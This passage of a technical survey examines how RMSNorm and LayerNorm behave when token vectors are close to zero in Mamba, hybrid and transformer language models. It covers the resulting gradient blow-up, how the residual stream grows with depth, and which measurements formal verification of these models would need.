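Gated models can have the same problem anywhere in a text. Models such as Mamba replace attention with a running summary of the earlier text, and hybrids such as Nemotron use both. In many of these models, a gate computed from the current token multiplies what the layer reads from the summary. If the token's vector is zero, so is the gate, and the earlier text can't restore the vector's size. The table follows one near-zero token through the first part of Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, where ε is 10⁻⁵ and seven Mamba blocks come before the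 first attention layer. The last column shows the same token when Liu and colleagues set only the first gate to its value for the word "the".

| Point in the model | RMS of the vector | Length of the loss gradient | RMS with the first gate opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁷ | 10³⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁷ |
| After Mamba block 1 | 3.7 × 10⁻³⁴ | 6 × 10³¹ | 0.011 |
| After Mamba block 3 | 2.5 × 10⁻²³ | 7 × 10²⁰ | 0.051 |
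| After Mamba block 5 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹³ | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 0.11 |
| After Mamba block 7 | 0.00015 | 356 | 0.37 |
| After the first attention layer | 0.13 | 3 | 0.33 |

The vector stays below √ε for twelve layers. A Mamba block can amplify it by a factor of more than 316 because the block contains a second normalization, whose input is also close to zero.

The gradient of 10³⁶ occurs in a released model, whereas results such as 10¹⁵⁰, which a verifier gets by multiplying worst-case constants over many layers, can look like artefacts of a crude method. The gradient describes only very small changes. Moving the embedding by 10⁻³⁶, about 15 percent of its length, would change the loss by about 1. But a certificate about changes to this embedding could cover only changes of roughly that size.

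Liu and colleagues avoided the compounding by training a hybrid model with 370 million parameters and 0.1 added to every gate. For an embedding of length 10⁻³⁰, the change reduced the largest gradient entry from 33,000 to 0.16 in the middle of a text, and from 1.6 × 10²⁸ to 0.13 at the start. The model predicted text about as well as before, although this comparison used only one run of each design. The comparison is also weak evidence on whether models benefit from the region near zero, because tokens with such small embeddings are too rare to affect average performance much.

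### Ordinary tokens and small initial weights

The RMS of ordinary embeddings can also be fairly close to √ε. In OLMoE, which has a width of 2,048, the embeddings of all tokens that appeared in Liu and colleagues' sample have lengths between 0.11 and 0.60, or RMS values between 0.0024 and 0.013. If ε is 10⁻⁵, the smallest of these RMS values are below √ε, and RMSNorm multiplies small changes to the sampled embeddings by 73 to 251 before applying the gain.

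These factors are large for changes measured in absolute terms, but a change of 0.001 in RMS is itself large for a vector whose RMS is 0.0024. A verifier can avoid most of the apparent fragility by setting the allowed change as a fraction of each embedding's length.

*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that training can benefit from fully normalizing small vectors. It compares models whose initial weights are the usual size with models whose initial weights are much smaller. At a width of 2,048, the activations at the start of training have an RMS of about 0.022 with the usual weights and 0.0005 with the small ones. With ε = 10⁻⁵, RMSNorm brings the smaller vectors to an RMS of about 0.15 instead of 1.

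Lowering ε to 10⁻¹² restores full normalization. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, this reduced the loss by about 0.038 with small initial weights and by only 0.001 with the usual weights. Hang and colleagues recommend small initial weights as the default. Using the smaller ε with them makes verification harder, because it raises the worst-case constant from 316 to 1,000,000.

Their activation sizes are those at the start of training, when the layers of the small-weight models together add about as much as the embedding itself, so the residual stream is small at every depth. The weights and activations can grow during training, and the lower loss doesn't show how large they become. It suggests, though, that a designer who builds in a high floor, such as an RMS of 0.4, should check how it affects training as well as the finished model.

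### Growth with depth describes the average token

The average vector is larger in deeper layers. *Intrinsic Structure (2026)* reports that the length of the residual stream grows by a factor of 4.3 across the layers it analyses in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. For Llama-3.2-1B, *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the mean length rises from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31. That model has only 16 layers, so the figures may belong to another model. At a width of 2,048 or 4,096, they correspond to an RMS of at least 0.14 at layer 0 and 14 at layer 31, both far above √ε.

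*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains the growth by considering layers that each add an independent random vector of length 1. After L layers, the sum has a typical length of √L, so a later layer has to add a longer vector to have the same influence. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) adds that the stream tends to grow unless the updates systematically point against it.

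Random updates would almost never cancel the residual stream. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two independent random directions typically differs from 0 by about 1/64. Complete cancellation needs a cosine of −1, which is 64 standard deviations away. A near-zero vector deep in a transformer would therefore have to come from a learned update, an input chosen to produce it, or a token whose vector started small and stayed small. Trained updates are not random, so this calculation does not prove that cancellation is rare in trained models.

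Designers are also trying to limit the growth. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* describes a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters that multiplies every sublayer's output by 0.1 before the residual connection. The hidden states grew much more slowly, and the validation loss of the Peri-LN version improved slightly, from 2.89 to 2.87. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* compares its design with standard models, whose streams become up to 120 times larger. A verifier can't assume that future models will have activations this large in their deeper layers.

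A single token's RMS can be far below any of these averages. If 9,999 tokens have an RMS of 1 and one token has an RMS of 0.001, the average is 0.9999. Unusually large vectors also distort the average. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports an 11-fold spike at the first position in layer 7 of Gemma-3-12B. In a ten-token text, one vector 11 times as long as the others doubles the mean.

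LayerNorm needs a different measurement because its floor depends on the RMS after centring. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports that the variance of learned position embeddings is roughly constant, apart from an exceptionally high value at the first position and a significantly low one at the last. These positions are worth checking, but the layer normalizes the sum of the token and position embeddings, and low variance in one doesn't imply low variance in the sum. Gokden's smallest variances are closer to the measurement needed to find the floor, but they cover only a few short prompts in one small model.

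### The measurements that are missing

For many pre-norm models, the published embedding tables are enough to determine how close to zero the first normalization layer operates. Liu and colleagues calculated the length of every embedding in their audit, so listing each model's smallest RMS and ε would take little extra work.

For later layers, a useful study would record the smallest s(x) at every normalization layer, along with the token and position that produced it. The model already computes s(x) whenever it runs. The test texts should include rare tokens, chat tags, many languages and inputs without a start marker. Percentiles of s(x) would show whether the small values are isolated cases or part of a long tail.

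Emadi's condition for shrinking LayerNorm Jacobians depends on s(x), but he recorded losses, gradients and attention patterns, not s(x). His attention results show why a typical value isn't enough, because in the middle layer he sampled, the median of the attention factor in his bound stayed close to 1 while the 5th percentile fell to between 0.26 and 0.58.

Sampling can only disprove a lower bound on the RMS, so it would help to search for small vectors as well. A researcher could start from a real text and adjust its embeddings within the allowed range to minimize the RMS at one layer. If the search found a vector near zero, no valid method could certify a useful lower bound for that range. If it didn't find one, it would be worth trying to prove a bound.

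A researcher could test whether a trained model uses small vectors by preventing each denominator from falling below a chosen value. If the predictions stayed the same on texts known to produce small vectors, the model could do without the extra amplification on those texts. If the predictions changed, a verifier who assumed a floor would miss part of what the model does. The experiments by Hang and colleagues don't answer this question because they changed ε before training, which let the weights adapt.
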